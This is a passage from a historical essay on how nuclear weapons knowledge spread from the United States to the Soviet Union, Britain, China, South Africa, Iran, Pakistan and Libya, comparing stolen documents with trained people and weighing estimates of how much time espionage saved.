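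None of this made the project much bigger at the time. In May 1945, with the best material arriving, Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people for the laboratory. Holloway estimates that the entire programme then employed about a thousand people, possibly fewer. Stalin turned it into a crash programme on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima. His spies had been telling his government for months that the Americans were close to a bomb, but he seems to have been persuaded by the fact that it worked and by what it did to a city.

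### The decision to copy

Soviet physicists were already working on their own bomb design. In *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Khariton, then 89, told the journalist Andrew Higgins that those with access to the stolen papers were reluctant to drop the Soviet design for an American one. Khariton and Kurchatov decided to copy the American design first because the explosions of 1945 had shown that it worked, relations with the United States were getting worse, and Stalin wanted a bomb quickly.

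The scientists had a personal reason to choose a design that was sure to work. A story circulated that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the first test failed, then used the same list to hand out medals. Holloway doubts that the list existed but thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position. Khariton told Higgins that they assumed another group, hidden from them, would replace them if they failed.

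Pyotr Kapitsa, perhaps the country's greatest physicist, opposed copying. In November 1945 he wrote to Stalin that the project was merely trying everything the Americans had done, and that the American way was long and expensive. He also compared Beria to a conductor who could wave the baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa soon lost his place on the project and his institute. There is some evidence that he was right about Soviet abilities. In 1951 Khariton's laboratory tested a bomb of its own design, which Khariton described as much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful. But by then the team had already built the copy, so this doesn't prove that an original design would have worked in 1949.

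Kapitsa's complaint about expense would not have troubled Stalin. In Kurchatov's record of their January 1946 meeting, *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, Stalin tells him that there is no need to look for the cheapest paths and that he should work "on a Russian scale". The Soviet Union went on to build plants for both plutonium and enriched uranium, as the United States had done. Its leaders knew by then that either would make a bomb, but they did not use the chance the papers had given them to save money by producing only one.

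### What remained to be done

In August 1945 the Soviet government had hardly prospected for uranium and did not know where it would get it. It did not find large deposits until 1946, in the Erzgebirge, in the Soviet zone of Germany. According to official figures for 1951, which Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in some way. About 200,000 of them were mining in Eastern Europe, more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made the bomb materials. In 1950 the CIA had estimated the total at 460,000. Prison camps supplied much of the manual labour.

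Soviet officials also searched Germany for materials and people. In May 1945 a party that included Khariton found a hidden store of uranium oxide in the town of Neustadt. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Most of the leading German nuclear scientists had gone west to avoid capture by the Soviet Union, but about 200 German specialists ended up in Soviet hands. They worked on enrichment and other problems, though not all of them worked directly for the bomb project. At the meeting in January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov to make the fullest use of Germany's people, equipment, experience and factories, and asked what the German scientists had contributed so far.

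The most important of them was probably Nikolaus Riehl, who was born in St Petersburg and had run the production of uranium metal for the German wartime project. He became a key figure at the Soviet plant that made metal for the reactors, and after the 1949 test he was the only German to receive the title Hero of Socialist Labour. Riehl knew how to run an industrial process, which a description of a bomb does not explain. He and his colleagues could not have helped much with the bomb itself, because the German project had never come close to building one. The Germans who worked on enrichment cannot have brought the first test forward either, since by Holloway's account the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. He adds that if the material had been available sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type weapon.

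Khariton's design laboratory opened in April 1946 at Sarov, a small town with a disused monastery and a minor armaments factory. The town then disappeared from Soviet maps. To build a working implosion bomb from a description, the staff had to develop the explosive parts, learn to make them reliably and test them without nuclear material. "We had sketches, but we did not have all the calculations," Khariton told Higgins. The staff therefore repeated the American calculations, partly to make sure that the sketches were not disinformation.

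Fear of a trick therefore led the Soviets to repeat much of the work that the design might have saved them. The repetition was probably still useful, since MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect a team without an experienced teacher to learn its skills in some such way. Britain, which later copied the same bomb, had people who had helped build the original. The Soviet bomb was probably not an exact copy either, and MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted that it would not be. Holloway's explanation is that an exact copy would have cost more.

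The project also used a public American document, the Smyth Report, which came out in Russian translation in 1946. It left out implosion, and Kurchatov probably learned little from it that he did not already know in more detail. But he could discuss it openly with his staff, and so could anyone else. An engineer in a ministry or factory who would never see Fuchs's papers could learn from it how the American plants fitted together and that they had worked. It may also have given Kurchatov a safe way to explain some of what he knew. It is hard to say how much this helped, but the project employed hundreds of thousands of people, and only a handful of them saw the stolen papers.

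Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but even with the American design and several years' worth of intelligence, he did not test one until 1949. Beria had to write to Stalin that they would miss the original date, and they later postponed the test again. American officials thought the 1949 test astonishingly early, though it was well behind the Soviet schedule.

### Estimates of the time saved

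Khariton told Higgins that the stolen plans "brought forward our explosion by two or three years". According to the Carnegie Corporation summary of Holloway's book, the best estimates are that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which is also a saving of two or three years. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that Kurchatov founded, put the saving at about one year. Zhang gives no figure but concludes that Soviet scientists could have done all the research themselves, though they would have needed much more time and money.

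Kovalchuk and colleagues report that foreign intelligence agencies did not expect a Soviet bomb before 1955. Colonel Raymond Franck, an economist at the US Air Force Academy, recalls in his foreword to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) that American strategy in the late 1940s assumed the Soviet Union was about a decade away from a bomb. The six years between 1949 and 1955 are a poor measure of how much time the spying saved, because the forecasters knew very little about the Soviet programme and, as Holloway points out in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, their dates varied widely. General Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium, and anyone who believed that would have predicted a late Soviet bomb with or without Fuchs's spying.

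The Russian estimates come from people with something at stake. Soviet authorities had always said that Soviet scientists made the bomb unaided. When people could discuss the history more openly, around 1990, retired intelligence officers claimed much of the credit, and many physicists learned for the first time that they had worked partly from stolen results. Khariton and a colleague, Yuri Smirnov, answered the intelligence veterans in *The Khariton version* (1993), denying that the bomb was the work of spies. Shamberg, an economist who had spent most of his career in the Soviet academic world, also complained of books that presented KGB agents as the fathers of the bomb. Holloway thought the quarrel was so bitter because it raised the question of whether Russia was condemned to catch up with the West by stealing from it.

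The Russian foreign intelligence service largely agreed with the physicists. Its first deputy head, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, admitted that Soviet scientists had used its material, but said they could not have understood it without already being close to the answer. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* reports that he was responding to an article about a newly declassified 1945 KGB report to Stalin on a Soviet physicist's conversation with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. The director of the Russian state archives had said the document confirmed an allegation by Pavel Sudoplatov, a retired spymaster, that Western physicists knowingly passed bomb secrets to the KGB. Russian intelligence and Western scientists had both rejected the allegation.

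Khariton's "two or three years" deserves some weight because he was defending the physicists in this quarrel, and a smaller number would have suited him better. But he was recalling the work more than forty years later. Holloway also interviewed him for the book, so their similar answers may not be independent. The estimate of one year comes from the physicists' own institute, which a low number would have suited, and it appears without any supporting calculation.

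### If the plutonium comes last

The estimates also depend on an assumption about which part of the bomb would have been ready last. In the event it was the plutonium. Kovalchuk and colleagues give the dates. The production reactor reached its design power in June 1948, and the plant that separated plutonium from its used fuel opened that December. The plant that turned the plutonium into metal opened in February 1949, and by the middle of the year there was enough for one bomb. The plant made the plutonium parts in August, and the test took place on the 29th. (Holloway recalls that problems closed the first reactor for a year. So long a stoppage is hard to fit between these dates, but any stoppage would have delayed the plutonium directly.)

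Counting from Stalin's decree of 20 August 1945, then, *M*, the time needed for the material, was about 3.9 years, and the explosion came about two months later. Nobody seems to have published a date on which everything except the plutonium was ready. Suppose that it was the beginning of 1949, which makes *D*, the time needed for the design, about 3.4 years. Now suppose that Fuchs had delivered even better drawings, which saved Khariton's laboratory another six months. By the formula for time saved,

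time saved = max(3.9, 3.4) − max(3.9, 2.9) = 0.

The laboratory would have finished in the middle of 1948 and then waited a year for its plutonium, so past a certain point, better information about the bomb could not have brought the test forward.

The same formula can be run backwards, with the plutonium date unchanged, to find how long the Soviet Union would have needed for its own design if the estimates are right. If the papers saved one year, a Soviet design would have been ready in the summer of 1950, and if they saved two or three, between the summers of 1951 and 1952. A Soviet design did explode in 1951, but this is weak support for Khariton's figure. The laboratory had worked on the copy first, and Khariton suggested to Higgins that after the first test there was not enough plutonium for another bomb until the second test. With the laboratory's full attention and first claim on the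 plutonium, a Soviet design would probably have been ready sooner.

The stolen papers may well have saved more time on the plutonium than on the bomb. Kurchatov had to choose between graphite and heavy-water reactors, and according to Kovalchuk and colleagues, graphite promised industrial-scale plutonium a year earlier. They say he based the decision on experiments and on what Soviet industry could produce. Zhang gives more credit to the spies, who had drawn Kurchatov's attention to both types in 1943 and then sent data from the American graphite reactors. If the spies' reports decided the matter, they could have saved about a year even if the bomb drawings saved no time.

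Kurchatov estimated that a hidden store of uranium oxide from Neustadt saved a year on the first experimental reactor. It may not have saved a year on the bomb, because his staff had begun designing the production reactor before the experimental one ran. Still, Kovalchuk and colleagues think all the intelligence saved only about that much time on the bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb papers

Fuchs described a bomb design in 1945 that the Americans then exploded, but his later papers were about the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had built. A hydrogen bomb gets its power from fusing light atoms and needs a fission bomb to set it off. Reports of American interest in such a weapon had been reaching Moscow since 1945. In November of that year Beria sent a physicist to Copenhagen to ask Niels Bohr about it, and Bohr said he thought a superbomb made of some new substance was "unreal".

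On 13 March 1948 Fuchs, by then back in Britain, gave a Soviet intelligence officer in London a detailed account of an early hydrogen bomb design by Edward Teller. Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, traces what followed using Russian archives that are closed to foreign scholars. A translation went to Stalin, Molotov and Beria on 20 April, and on 10 June the government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. Physicists were studying Fuchs's new papers within about six weeks, whereas the MAUD report had waited more than a year for a physicist to read it.

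Access to the stolen papers was still very narrow. Zeldovich, who led one group, was allowed to see them, but two of his assistants in Moscow were not. A second group, under Igor Tamm, had to check and improve Zeldovich's calculations without seeing the papers. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm have some measurements that the spies had obtained. The officials who considered the request objected to showing the documents to "extra" people and sent Tamm the numbers with no source attached. They arrived on 27 April. An American journal issue dated 15 April contained similar data.

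Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, had thought of a different scheme in autumn 1948. His colleagues called it the *sloika*, after a cheap pastry. It became the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953. Teller had thought of something similar, but Goncharov found that Sakharov reached the idea independently.

American physicists argued about the damage without knowing any of this. In May 1952 Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at wartime Los Alamos, wrote to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that work done in 1950 had shown every important point of the early American programme to be wrong. If the Russians had started from Fuchs's information about it, he argued, they must have failed in the same way. Teller replied that the Soviet Union might be well ahead. He thought the right design could have grown out of the early ideas, and he feared that Fuchs had given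 away one that had since become central to it.

Holloway reads the Russian evidence as showing that Bethe was right about the design, which Soviet scientists tried in vain to turn into a usable weapon until early 1954. Teller was right that Fuchs had passed on the crucial idea, although Fuchs later told the FBI that he hadn't. But the Soviet physicists did not see what the idea could be used for, and neither had Teller until about March 1951. In 1954 the Soviet physicists worked out the equivalent of the successful American design on their own, and they tested it in November 1955.

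Kurchatov had been able to check the stolen fission data against his own laboratory's results. Zeldovich's group lacked some of the essential measurements, so it could not easily have caught the mistake, which the Americans themselves did not catch until 1950.

It doesn't follow that the papers delayed the Soviet Union by six years. Zeldovich and his colleagues had proposed something similar as early as December 1945, and the Americans had followed Teller's design for years without anyone misleading them. The papers also helped the Soviet Union, because they led the government to set up Tamm's group, which produced the first Soviet hydrogen bomb without having read them.

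## Britain, China, South Africa and Iran: what trained people brought

When Britain decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb, it chose to copy the American weapon that Khariton's laboratory was already copying from stolen papers. Both programmes owed much of what they knew to Klaus Fuchs. Dennis points out that the Soviet Union had his documents, while Britain had Fuchs himself. Britain also had his colleagues from Los Alamos. If the skill of making a bomb lies in people rather than documents, Britain should have had the easier job, but its copy took about five years, a year longer than the Soviet one.

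### The British veterans

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, spread widely through its divisions. Several, including Peierls, Fuchs and Geoffrey Taylor, did work central to the laboratory. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration by barring the United States from giving nuclear secrets even to its allies. British scientists who were still there lost access to papers they had written only days before.

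Britain had agreed to leave its written records in America, so its Los Alamos veterans wrote down what they remembered in a "working manual". According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the veterans hoped it would spare Britain "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially helpful, because reporting to Soviet intelligence had given him an outstanding memory of what the laboratory had done. He was also useful because, unlike his colleagues, he had taken written material away with him.

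The veterans could clearly list the bomb's components and explain the principle behind it, but Fuchs had already given Moscow that information in writing. They knew much less about how to make the components. None of them had worked in every part of the laboratory, and a physicist can know what a finished plutonium part should be like without knowing how to produce one. They had learned some tricks for handling plutonium, but their knowledge of its metallurgy was "sketchy". None of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold the molten metal without reacting with it.

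Their experience also affected the choice of route. Staff who had stayed in Britain during the war wanted to enrich uranium, while those who had been in America argued for plutonium. Britain chose plutonium because a reactor was cheaper than an enrichment plant of equivalent output, and it made no highly enriched uranium until 1954. The Soviet Union had much the same information on paper and paid for both routes.

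### Five years and five thousand staff

In November 1944 a group of senior British scientists in Washington planned a post-war atomic research establishment with a staff of under 400, to cover both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the atomic programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers. That total includes production plants, so it isn't directly comparable with the plan for a single research establishment. But over 1,000 of those people worked on weapons alone, more than twice the staff planned for reactors and weapons together. The plan was far too small even though Peierls, one of the planners, was working at Los Alamos at the time and could see how many people a bomb took.

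Some of the trouble was in jobs the veterans thought they understood, such as making the shaped explosive charges. Despite much work on casting, they could not stop the charges from shrinking unevenly in their moulds. For the firing circuits, they often had to invent the techniques, which the women on the production line then had to practise until they were reliable. By 1952, some of Britain's bomb-making skill therefore belonged to production workers who had never been to Los Alamos.

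Poverty and government politics explain part of the five years. The war had used up Britain's gold and dollar reserves, and early in 1947 factories stopped for lack of coal. Other parts of the government had different priorities and were slow to release skilled staff. Britain had less to spend on fissile material than the United States or the Soviet Union, and it had to repeat experiments because the detailed results had stayed in America.

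The plutonium also arrived late. Britain's two production reactors, at Windscale on the north-west coast of England, started up in October 1950 and June 1951, and MacKenzie and Spinardi list the supply of plutonium among the problems the team solved "only at the eleventh hour". By the formula for time saved, finishing the design sooner could hardly have brought the test forward without earlier plutonium. The date of the first test is therefore a poor measure of the veterans' contribution, since they may have saved years of design work without changing it.

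### Why the copy changed

The British team wanted to keep "the safe feeling" of making something that was known to work, but gave it up because of concerns about carrying the bomb by aircraft. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground. The British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon and wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight, but then began to worry that this might accidentally start a chain reaction.

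In September 1950 William Penney, the Los Alamos veteran who led the weapon work, decided to redesign the centre of the bomb. His staff calculated the likely results on mechanical calculators, much as Los Alamos had done. In the middle of 1951 they changed the design again, to a more complicated one that was more sensitive to flaws in the explosive charges. They still could not make the charges to exactly the right shape, and it was the summer of 1952 before firing trials reassured them that the flaws would not matter. The bomb worked at the first attempt, off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

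MacKenzie and Spinardi count the British bomb as support for their prediction that copies will differ from originals. It is weak support, because the British altered the design deliberately, for safety, and would have done so even with perfect instructions. It may be better evidence for the value of the veterans. A team that changes a proven design twice in its last two years, and still succeeds first time, probably understands more than a set of drawings could have taught it. Khariton's laboratory left its bigger changes until after it had tested the copy. (Then again, Penney had no Beria to answer to, so the British may simply have been freer to take the risk.)

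### China's Soviet teachers

Chinese leaders knew they were short of trained people when they adopted a plan for nuclear weapons in January 1955. Two weeks later Premier Zhou Enlai told his colleagues that China would need at least 300 to 500 specialists and that students would take four or five years to train. He wanted universities to gradually release their atomic physicists from administrative work, even if one university's dean became merely honorary. The speech appears in Shen and Xia (2012), *Between Aid and Restriction*, a study of Soviet nuclear aid that draws on Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants.

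Soviet help was at first civilian. Soviet specialists helped build a research reactor and a cyclotron (a machine that accelerates atomic particles) outside Beijing, and leading Chinese physicists worked at a new joint institute at Dubna, near Moscow. In May 1957 Evgeny Vorobyev, a close aide of Kurchatov, brought a team of about a dozen to the Institute of Physics in Beijing. Shen and Xia say the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when he arrived and 6,000 when he left in November 1959. The second number must include many people with only brief training. Estimates of the number of Soviet specialists in the Chinese nuclear programme range from 640, in Russian sources, to more than 1,000, according to a former Chinese vice-minister.

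Soviet help with the bomb itself began with an agreement of October 1957, which promised China enrichment equipment and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints. Shen and Xia think Khrushchev agreed to it personally, in return for Mao's support against his rivals in Moscow. According to the Nuclear Museum, an online history of the atomic age, a Soviet delegation under the weapon designer Evgeny Negin came to Beijing in June 1958 to explain how such a weapon is made.

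Moscow let each lecturer discuss only the part of a 1951 Soviet bomb he had been responsible for, and Soviet leaders turned down a proposal to share a more advanced design. MacKenzie and Spinardi, writing before much of this was public, thought that China had received nothing as detailed as Fuchs's description. They quote a Chinese memory of the Soviet designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The lecturers recalled telling the Chinese everything they wanted to know within the limits. Both memories could be accurate, since the Chinese may not have known which questions to ask.

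Other advisers were unsure what they were allowed to say. According to a 1957 report to the Soviet leadership, some of those sent to China as teachers had never received instructions about secrets. Afraid of punishment, they kept quiet or repeated what newspapers had already published. Two years later, a Soviet missile general had orders to telephone Moscow whenever he was in doubt about a question. An expert under such orders may be less useful to his hosts than a good written report.

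Training with rockets went much better. In December 1957 the Soviet Union delivered two trainloads of R-2 missiles and related equipment, already obsolete by Soviet standards, and sent 103 specialists to teach Chinese soldiers to use them. For the first three months the teaching was one to one. By July 1958, 1,357 soldiers could operate the missiles. Operating a missile is much easier than designing a bomb, but the soldiers also had the missiles in front of them and teachers who were free to explain them.

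### What the advisers left behind

The teaching model of the bomb never reached China. It sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while Soviet officials asked Moscow for a decision. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to Beijing that it was holding the model back to avoid spoiling talks with the West on a nuclear test ban. The letter added that this would not slow China down, because China would need at least two more years to produce fissile material and would have no use for the technical data before then. This argument suited the Soviet leaders, but it follows the same reasoning as the formula for time saved.

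By 23 August 1960 the last Soviet specialists had left the Chinese nuclear industry, taking important blueprints with them. Of the 30 industrial projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, nine were complete. Another nine had to shut down for lack of equipment and materials. The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* singles out the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which was essential to the bomb and still unfinished. Chinese engineers had not yet mastered some of the key technology, and Shen and Xia report that the engineers often had to start a project over.

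Some of the advisers gave documents to their Chinese colleagues before they left. Two weapon designers shredded theirs, but Chinese teams pieced the legible shreds together and found useful data on implosion.

In July 1959 Zhou allowed eight years for China to build a bomb by its own efforts, but it took a little over five. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, about nine years after the programme began, which was much longer than the American, Soviet and British programmes took. Several hundred thousand people had worked on it, including tens of thousands of peasants with basic training in finding and refining uranium. Like the British, the Chinese had most of their trouble with practical engineering rather than nuclear physics.

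Historians disagree about how much Soviet help mattered. Shen and Xia argue that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements it signed with Moscow. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* concludes that China was not dependent on Soviet aid, citing a study by two Chinese scholars who found that the programme was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets left. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a programme can survive the loss of its teachers once they have done most of their work, and by 1960 China had a trained workforce and several finished plants.

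China moved much more quickly from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. Hui Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, dates the country's first hydrogen bomb test to December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic test. That is the shortest interval among the five original nuclear powers, and China managed it with no Soviet specialists in the country. One explanation is that the staff had learned how to build weapons by building one. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters less in going from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Three of the four countries that followed the United States in taking that step did so faster than the Americans had.

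### Students sent abroad

Most nuclear states have run training programmes like China's, though China's was unusually large. Carrigan found that a successful nuclear programme typically educates its scientists at home, sends some of them to foreign nuclear laboratories early on, and then brings them back to expand the programme and train others. She sees this pattern in Britain, France and China in the 1950s and later in India, Pakistan, Iraq and Iran. The foreign training is often in civilian nuclear energy.

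South Africa is her main example. In the 1950s it had scientists who understood the theory of nuclear energy but did not know how to build or run a nuclear programme. Western countries were willing to teach them, partly because of colonial ties and partly because the United States was promoting peaceful nuclear technology through Atoms for Peace. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and at least one of them, J. W. de Villiers, went on to lead the country's Atomic Energy Board. Waldo Stumpf, another of the board's heads, had worked on the West German fast-reactor programme at Karlsruhe. Some of the South Africans worked alongside veterans of the Manhattan Project. MacKenzie and Spinardi date the weapons programme from 1971 and the first weapon to 1979, well after the training that made this work possible. The government dismantled its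 weapons in the early 1990s.

Hardly any of this training was about weapons, but it was useful because much of a bomb programme is ordinary nuclear engineering, chemistry and metallurgy. Dennis similarly notes that most experimental physicists in the United States in the 1930s had built amateur radios as a hobby and brought practical skill with electronics to the bomb. He also writes that Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, but early builders elsewhere often could not get one working without one of Lawrence's students. Merle Tuve, an outstanding physicist in Washington, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his worked.

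Tuve imported his expert, but according to Carrigan, successful nuclear states have almost never imported experts for any significant part of a weapons programme. Part of her evidence comes from the 1990s, when Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapon scientists would go to work for Libya, North Korea or Pakistan. Many of the scientists emigrated, but they went to the West.

The rule needs some qualification. The wartime American and British projects relied heavily on refugees from Europe. The Soviet Union used about 200 German specialists, and China had hundreds of Soviet ones, though they were on loan from an ally that could recall them. Carrigan's cases do show that states have seldom hired individual experts to build a bomb for them. That might be because such experts are of little use without trained local staff, or only because few of them were willing to go. The absence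 of foreign experts doesn't distinguish successful programs from failed ones, since Libya didn't recruit them and still failed.

### The foreign specialist in Iran

The best-known apparent exception came to light in November 2011, four years after Carrigan's article, when the IAEA reported that a foreign expert had helped Iran with explosives technology of a kind used in nuclear weapons. By Dennis's account, Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers to make the electronics for fast-acting detonators. The United States had paid for many programmes to keep such people from selling their skills, but they had apparently not reached this man.

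Iran rejected the report, said the intelligence behind it was fabricated, and maintained that its nuclear work was entirely peaceful. According to the IAEA's report, the specialist had officially come to help Iran use explosives to make tiny industrial diamonds. That work requires much the same knowledge as nuclear weapons work, so his presence in Iran does not prove what he taught.

Even in the IAEA's account, he helped with one part of a weapon, and Dennis thinks Iran might have developed the detonators without him. The Iranians could not have learned from his teaching whether a complete device would work, which Dennis says they could learn only from a test. Iran also had a much larger source of foreign training. According to Carrigan, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites by 2003, while Western governments were watching for Russian scientists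 who might leave.

### Papers and people compared

MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates allow a rough comparison of the first four programmes after the American one. France is useful for comparison because, as far as they could find, it copied nobody. Some French physicists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but on fissile materials rather than on the bomb.

| Country | Foreign help with weapon design | Start and first test | Years |
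|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Detailed stolen description | 1945–1949 | 4 |
| Britain | Los Alamos veterans and their manual | 1947–1952 | 5 |
| France | None known | 1955–1960 | 5 |
| China | Restricted lectures and shredded papers | about 1955–1964 | 9 |

By these figures, having the best-informed people was no better than having no help, and slightly worse than having stolen papers. But the countries differed in too many other ways for the order to mean much. The Soviet Union put hundreds of thousands of people to work on Stalin's orders, while Britain was short of money and skilled staff. France started eight years after Britain, when much more had been published. Its effort was also large, with more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those producing plutonium, and three times as many in 1959. China had to build much of the industry that the others already had.

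Events within each programme are more informative. If the British veterans had brought home skills that could not be written down, the worst problems should have been in work that none of them had done. Plutonium metallurgy fits that expectation, but the explosive charges do not. When the Soviet specialists left China, plants were unfinished and engineers had to begin again, which suggests that the specialists knew things their pupils did not. But Soviet equipment also stopped coming, so the setback cannot be attributed to lost expertise alone.

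There is better evidence that trained people bring a general ability to do nuclear work than that they bring the specific skills for making a bomb. British, Chinese and South African scientists learned from foreigners how to run reactors and laboratories, and each country's own staff then worked out most of the weapon. That general ability also affects how much a country can learn from documents. In 1957 the Institute of Physics in Beijing had about 60 nuclear physicists, and few people in China could have learned much from a bag of shredded notes on implosion, but by 1960, after foreign teaching, some could.

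## A Chinese bomb design in Pakistan and Libya

About twenty years after China lost its Soviet teachers in 1960, Chinese weapon scientists gave Pakistan the drawings of a fission bomb and lectured on how to make it. The bomb was probably CHIC-4, the Western name for a device that China tested in 1966. Around the end of 2001, A. Q. Khan's illicit supply network passed a copy of the papers to Libya. Pakistan and Libya therefore held much the same documents, though their resources were very different. Libya later gave up its copy, so outside experts have been able to read it.

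### The exchange between China and Pakistan

Khan could offer China centrifuge technology in return. In the 1970s he worked for URENCO, a European company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin fast to separate the isotopes. Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* traces the first Pakistani centrifuge to a URENCO design. According to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), Mao Zedong and Pakistani prime minister Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto agreed on the terms of a nuclear exchange in 1976. That September Khan went to Mao's funeral with the Pakistani delegation and briefed senior Chinese nuclear officials on the technology he had taken.

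China's enrichment work was lagging, and Pakistan helped it build a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong. Jha (2009) reports Khan's claim that Pakistan flew out 135 planeloads of machines and instruments, and that teams from each country spent weeks at a time in the other. Khan had European drawings and could presumably have sent China copies, but the two sides thought it worth moving people and equipment, even though China had been building nuclear weapons for more than a decade.

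Pakistan needed help with enrichment too. Khan told Pakistani television in 2009 that his laboratory first enriched uranium on 6 April 1978 and reached weapons grade early in 1983 (Aftergood, 2009, *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program*). Pakistan had set up the laboratory in 1976, so it took about seven years to make bomb material, even with a director who had brought drawings and first-hand experience from Europe. Khan's colleagues were struggling to make uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, and China sent a supply. In another account, Khan said this gas allowed the laboratory to begin producing bomb-grade uranium in 1982, a year earlier than he said on television.

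In *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes*, Smith and Warrick describe a Pakistani military aircraft that left Urumqi, China, in 1982 with five steel boxes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. According to A. Q. Khan, the uranium came with a blueprint for a simple weapon that China had already tested. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who held senior posts in Pakistan's nuclear administration, dates China's gift to 1981. *Eating Grass*, Rajiv's (2014) review of the brigadier's history of the programme, notes that this was just after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June, when Pakistan feared a similar attack on its enrichment plant at Kahuta.

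China also explained the drawings. The papers that later turned up in Libya included dated, handwritten notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapon experts, whom the note-takers named. Arms Control Wonk's *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Design That Ended Up in Libya* quotes this description from the analysts David Albright and Corey Hinderstein. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) reports that officials who knew the papers thought the notes showed China advising Pakistani scientists on the finer points over several years. If these accounts are right, China gave Pakistan the drawings, the uranium and better teaching than China had received from Soviet lecturers.

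### How far to trust Khan

Most of the detail comes from Khan, who wrote it down after Pakistani authorities detained him in 2004. "The Chinese gave us drawings of the nuclear weapon," he wrote in an account sent to his wife and quoted in the Deccan Herald. He passed his papers to Simon Henderson, a former journalist who had corresponded with him for years, and Henderson gave them to the *Washington Post*.

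In *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan*, Albright and his colleague Paul Brannan warn against relying on such statements. They argue that Khan wrote his 2004 confession under intense pressure to play down his own part in the smuggling and blame others. When the *Post* published his claims about Iran in 2010, Khan told reporters that the story was a "pack of lies", although the newspaper had verified that he wrote the statement behind it. Their criticism concerned Iran, but Khan's motive applies to China as well, since he needed to show that nuclear trading was government policy. On the other hand, saying that China supplied the design takes some credit away from Khan, whom many people call the father of the Pakistani bomb.

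Other sources lend his account some support. Declassified American records published by the National Security Archive (2004) show that in December 1982 Chinese officials refused to give the American embassy an "unequivocal answer" on whether they were helping Pakistan to make a bomb. In June 1983 State Department analysts concluded that China had helped Pakistan to produce fissile material, and possibly with "nuclear device design". Smith and Warrick report that American officials say they have known of the uranium transfer for decades and once confronted China about it in private. China denied it. Pakistan's foreign ministry dismissed the *Post*'s 2009 report as "baseless", according to Democracy Now!'s *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties* (2009).

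The Libyan papers make it close to certain that China gave Pakistan a bomb design. They are the best evidence because some of them are in Chinese. The National Security Archive wrote in March 2004 that until they appeared, no public evidence had conclusively linked China to Pakistan's weapons. The claim that China also gave Pakistan uranium still rests on the word of Khan and of officials who have not published their evidence.

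### What Pakistan still had to do

Pakistan first tested a nuclear weapon in May 1998, some sixteen years after the design arrived, but the gap is weak evidence of how long it needed to build one. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States set aside its sanctions on Pakistan on condition that it did not test, so Pakistan had good reason to wait even if it had a bomb.

Cold tests, which are trials of a bomb's explosives and other parts without the fissile material, are more useful. According to Feroz Hassan Khan's history, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission carried out its first cold test in 1983, and A. Q. Khan's laboratory followed with its own a year later. In December 1984 A. Q. Khan wrote to President Zia ul-Haq that a weapon was ready and that Pakistan could set it off at a week's notice.

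If the accounts are right, Pakistan had a tested design and the uranium for two bombs by 1982 at the latest, so it did not have to wait for its own fissile material. The remaining work was presumably turning the design into a device, which took between two and three years by A. Q. Khan's own dates. Khariton's laboratory, which also began with somebody else's design, took a little over three years from its opening to its test, and may have spent part of that time waiting for plutonium.

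The figure for Pakistan could be longer or shorter. Khan was writing to a president he wanted to impress, and nobody tested the weapon he described. American analysts thought in June 1983 that Pakistan still had far to go. By Khan's account, the Chinese uranium stayed in storage until 1985, so either Pakistan had no finished weapon to put it in or the government preferred to save it. Feroz Hassan Khan says Pakistan had no operational deterrent until about 1995, but by that he means weapons the armed forces could deliver, which require much more than a working device. The Commission carried out 24 cold tests of different designs between 1983 and 1995, more than a programme would have needed if it only had to follow a Chinese drawing.

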